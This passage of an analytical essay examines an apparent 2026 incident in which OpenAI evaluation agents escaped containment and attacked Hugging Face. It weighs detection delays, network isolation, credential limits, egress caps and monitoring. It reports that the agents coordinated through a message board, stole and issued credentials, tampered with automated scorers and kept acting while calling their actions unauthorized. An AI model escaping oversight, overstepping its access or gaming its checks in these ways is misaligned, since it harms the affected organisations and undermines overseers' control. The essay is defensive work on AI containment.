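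OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July alert didn't know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. Some of its staff had known about the board for weeks. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have".

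The alert that finally ended the activity came at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. The full shutdown came in stages:

| Date | What OpenAI shut down |
|---|---|
| 20 July | The evaluation itself, across the company, and at first all outbound connections from the research containers |
| By 23 July | All known work using the main research model's family, whose weights OpenAI locked away |
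| 25 July | All training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | One more version from the same family, which had seen little use and which staff had missed |

The decisive alert came eleven and a half days after the agents returned to the internet on 8 July, and the first step to stop them came 5.6 hours later. Detection again took about 98% of the total time. Its share falls if the response is counted until OpenAI had shut down the last version, which took ten days. The first measure is fairer for this incident because OpenAI had already stopped the runs containing the agents behind the July attack by then. But if a lab needs to contain the model itself, ten days is a long time to find every running version.

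Most of the delay after 27 June was in deciding what to do. The alert worked and the responders understood roughly what was happening, but 22 days passed before anyone stopped the evaluations for good. The nearest equivalent in Schwartau's jewellery shop example is the 20 seconds the police spend checking whether the alarm call looks real.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That is fair for July, since OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on the 17th to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data, and learned only three days later that its own agents were probably responsible. The conclusion is less complete for June, because better monitoring would have sent another alert to people who had already decided that this kind of activity was acceptable.

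### If discovery takes hours

With detection times like these, neither organisation could have counted on stopping a model from learning a network and then misusing it. The 5.6 hours OpenAI took to act after the alert would alone have used up most of the estimated range. AISI's one-hour response would have left between zero and 6.7 hours for detection.

The comparison is somewhat harsh, since learning a network is only part of an attack. OpenAI's agents reached the internet more than three days before they obtained anything from inside Hugging Face. But the agents triggered the alerts that ended both incidents only after they had found something useful. If a model needs only hours to learn a network, a lab that relies on catching it in time would have to detect the exploration itself.

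OpenAI's new rules allow about an hour between a monitor detecting worrying activity and staff pausing it. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detection. For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. An hour is fast enough for a model at the slow end of the range, but for a model at the fast end it is enough only if the monitor reacts almost as soon as the model starts exploring.

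A model that inherits another's work can learn its surroundings faster than estimated. In AISI's incident, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Stopping a run therefore gives the laboratory a fresh start only if staff also find and remove what the agent left behind.

The more important change at OpenAI may be that, under the new rules, a serious alert leads to a pause unless somebody can show that it is false. In June, the evaluation continued unless somebody decided to stop it. Schwartau likewise recommends that management agree in advance on the reaction each condition calls for, so that the administrator can react first and phone management afterwards.

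This rule might not have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, because the responders didn't think the alarm was false. They knew agents were scanning the network and judged this was no reason to stop. OpenAI is also drawing up severity levels that specify which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and these would apply more directly to what the responders saw.

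Laboratories do have one advantage in that they control some of the delays that no model can shorten. If two employees must approve any access to a store of model weights, and they take until the next morning, even the fastest model has to wait.

### Defences that don't depend on speed

A model gains little from quickly learning exactly where the weights are if it cannot reach them or send them anywhere. Several defences aim to stop it from doing either, and they help even if nobody is monitoring it.

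Separating networks limits what a model can reach from where it starts. OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run inside isolated virtual machines, with one layer of network controls around the sandbox and a second, independent layer around the wider cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still use, because the agents got out through the shared software service in July.

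The layers need to be independent because a model may make many attempts. Suppose a single layer fails against one agent in 100. If 700 agents each try once, about as many as took part in the Hugging Face attack, the chance that at least one gets through is 99.9%. With two independent layers, the chance falls to about 7%. These failure rates are invented, and the real benefit of a second layer could be much smaller because agents that share notes don't make independent attempts. If both layers rely on the same service, an agent that takes over that service gets past both.

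A model gains less from finding a credential if that credential is narrow. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for its software service and removed it from new workloads after the July outage. A credential that belongs to one run and gives access to one resource is of little use to other agents, and staff can cancel it without interrupting anyone else's work.

Short credential lifetimes help because intruders don't always use a credential as soon as they find it. OpenAI's agents waited more than 27 hours between finding a key to Hugging Face's source code and listing the code it opened. If the key had expired after eight hours, they would have needed a new one, though they might have found it, since they still had access to the systems where they found the first. On 9 July, however, agents obtained credentials from OpenAI's own service that were valid for a year.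 Expiry dates also stop helping once an intruder can issue its own credentials, as a model did on 19 July using material that earlier agents had left behind. Replacing stolen keys after an incident therefore matters as much as limiting their lifetimes.

Denying outbound traffic by default limits a program to destinations on an approved list. All 19 actions AISI counted took place on the live internet, so a short list might have prevented them even if nobody had noticed the agents. AISI is adding to its cyber ranges the finer network controls that its other evaluations already had, and will now require staff to justify internet access each time. OpenAI is limiting research systems to a small set of approved destinations and barring high-risk work from reaching the internet even indirectly. The approved destinations are the weak points, because an agent that takes one over can use it as a way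 out.

### Why weights are easier to hold than ideas

A laboratory can undo much of what a model does inside its systems by rebuilding machines and changing keys, but it can't recall a copy of the weights that has left the lab. RAND, an American research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that anyone who obtains the weights can use the model without restrictions if they also have its architecture and enough computing power. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. According to SecurityWeek, RAND identified almost forty ways to steal weights and proposed five levels of security against them.

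RAND wrote mainly about theft by people, but two of its observations apply equally well to a model trying to copy itself. The weights of leading models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. Most uses also don't require read access to the whole file, so a laboratory can put the weights behind an interface that answers requests without handing them over. This wouldn't interfere with a model's work, since the model doesn't need to open the file containing its own weights.

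The size of a model's weights helps protect them because large files take longer to copy, and the laboratory can calculate how long. The copying time is the file's size divided by the connection's speed, which is set by a cap on outgoing traffic. The table compares an assumed two terabytes of weights with the 731-megabyte private dataset that OpenAI's agents copied from Hugging Face.

| Cap on outgoing traffic | Dataset (731 megabytes) | Weights (2 terabytes) |
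|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 0.6 seconds | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 58 seconds | 44 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 1.6 hours | 185 days |

With the tightest cap, P for the weights is about six months, so even detection as slow as OpenAI's in July would come in time. Greater intelligence doesn't make the connection faster, though a model could look for one that the cap doesn't cover. The cap has to apply to the total data leaving the protected systems, and laboratories need fast internal connections to move weights between their own machines. RAND notes that companies must keep commercial models available online, which limits how far those models can be isolated.

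The same cap barely protects small pieces of information. In a July 2026 report extending the earlier work, RAND explains that a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but that insights into how to build better models are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. These insights can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A model passing on a research idea would need to send only a page or two, so the laboratory would have to rely on its other defences.

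RAND's highest security level describes systems that could plausibly withstand the most capable state attackers. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun turning this level into a standard for AI data centres.

### Stopping without a decision

Automatic stopping removes the need for the judgement that took 22 days at OpenAI. OpenAI is building tools that can halt all evaluations of a given type at once, and a system that ends a run if the staff it alerts don't respond quickly. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases. AISI is introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

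Unlike these systems, a time limit on every run doesn't depend on detecting something first. The July attack provides some accidental evidence that a limit would help. When a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, the attack slowed down, although nobody at OpenAI knew about it. But a limit of a few hours would interrupt legitimate work that takes days, and it would achieve less if agents could leave notes for their successors.

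A laboratory can also give models fewer reasons to look for a way out. In some AISI runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution, and many of OpenAI's agents had tasks that may have been impossible. AISI is adding checks that its tasks can be solved as intended, and OpenAI is training its models to report a broken task or stop. These changes should reduce incidents but won't eliminate them, because AISI's agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had all the instructions they needed.

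### Would wider monitoring have caught it?

Before July, OpenAI used software to check the written reasoning of many models in training, and of most of its internal coding agents, for signs of misbehaviour. It wasn't running on the evaluations that led to the attack. OpenAI now requires it whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. OpenAI claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

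The claim is plausible because many of the agents were frank. One called its own actions "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. OpenAI also found that the agents' attempts to tamper with their records almost all targeted automated scorers, and that the attempts it saw didn't alter the logs its monitors read.

However, no outside researcher has confirmed it. Wijk and colleagues saw OpenAI's report only after publication, and their investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies. METR, where two of them work, had argued in July that independent investigators should examine whether a developer's countermeasures would reliably fix the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

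OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour when it reviewed past runs. If its current system includes those improvements, it would be surprising if the system missed the incident, and catching it would be only weak evidence that the system would catch the next one. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may look different.

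"More than a day" also leaves the agents time to explore a lot before the alert. They first obtained Hugging Face's internal settings early on 11 July, so an alert early on 10 July would satisfy the claim, even though they had by then been on the internet for two days. Somebody would also have to act on the alert for it to help.

Anselm Küsters made the most general criticism in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, before OpenAI published its report. Küsters argues that recognising bad behaviour in one case afterwards is very different from having a monitor pick it out from millions of runs and raise an alarm during normal operation. Küsters also cites research in which models learned to hide their intentions when writing out their reasoning, but continued to cheat.

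Küsters took the incident as a sign that monitoring of reasoning had failed, but OpenAI later disclosed that it hadn't been monitoring the reasoning in those evaluations, so that part of the argument no longer holds. The point about millions of runs still stands, and OpenAI hasn't published the false-alarm rate needed to resolve it.

### What containment costs

Suppose a laboratory has a million agent runs a week, of which 100 involve something serious. Its monitor catches 95 of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. Staff then receive about 1,095 alerts a week, of which fewer than one in ten is real. At 30 minutes each, checking them takes about 550 hours, the full-time work of 14 people. Cutting the false alarms to one in 100,000 runs leaves about 105 alerts, of which nine in ten are real. (All of these numbers are invented.)

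The share of false alarms affects safety as well as staffing. A rule that pauses work unless somebody can exclude a problem is easy to follow when alerts are rare and usually right. If it stops a thousand harmless experiments a week, researchers will press for exceptions, and responders will get used to finding reasons to dismiss alerts. OpenAI's plan to reserve the strictest response for the most severe alerts should help, provided that the monitor identifies those alerts correctly.

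Research also slows down. By late August, OpenAI had paused some of the training of its latest models and moved staff to security and alignment, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It described "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Containment was not the only reason, because OpenAI was also checking how its models behaved. Still, such delays create understandable pressure to loosen controls. The service that OpenAI's agents exploited was itself a compromise, meant to let them install software without giving them access to the whole internet.

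AISI faces a different trade-off because it tests what a capable attacker could do with a model, and real attackers have internet access. If it restricts its agents too much, it may underestimate the danger. Its planned controls are meant to keep its tests as realistic as possible.

The hardest problem to reduce is that some agents' normal work looks like discovery. An agent that fixes software lists files, reads settings and tries connections, much as an intruder does. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings most when the tools they expected were missing or broken, which is also when a conscientious engineer would start looking around. OpenAI also says it sometimes wants an agent to find a shortcut, so the boundary is difficult to draw in training. The resemblance is even closer in a hacking test, because scanning a network can be part of the assignment. That may be why the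 alert on 27 June didn't worry the people who received it, though OpenAI hasn't explained their reasoning.

One way to avoid this problem is to judge an agent more by which systems it contacts than by how its behaviour looks. If staff list the systems each run needs before it starts, contact with any other system is a reason to stop the run, even if the agent is only being thorough. AISI now recommends limiting in advance what an agent could do if it went beyond its task. OpenAI is adding decoys, which work similarly because no run should need to touch them. Lists of needed systems are easiest to write for evaluations, where the designers built the target network and know what is in it. They are much harder to write for open-ended research, because supervisors may not know which files the agent will need until it asks for them.
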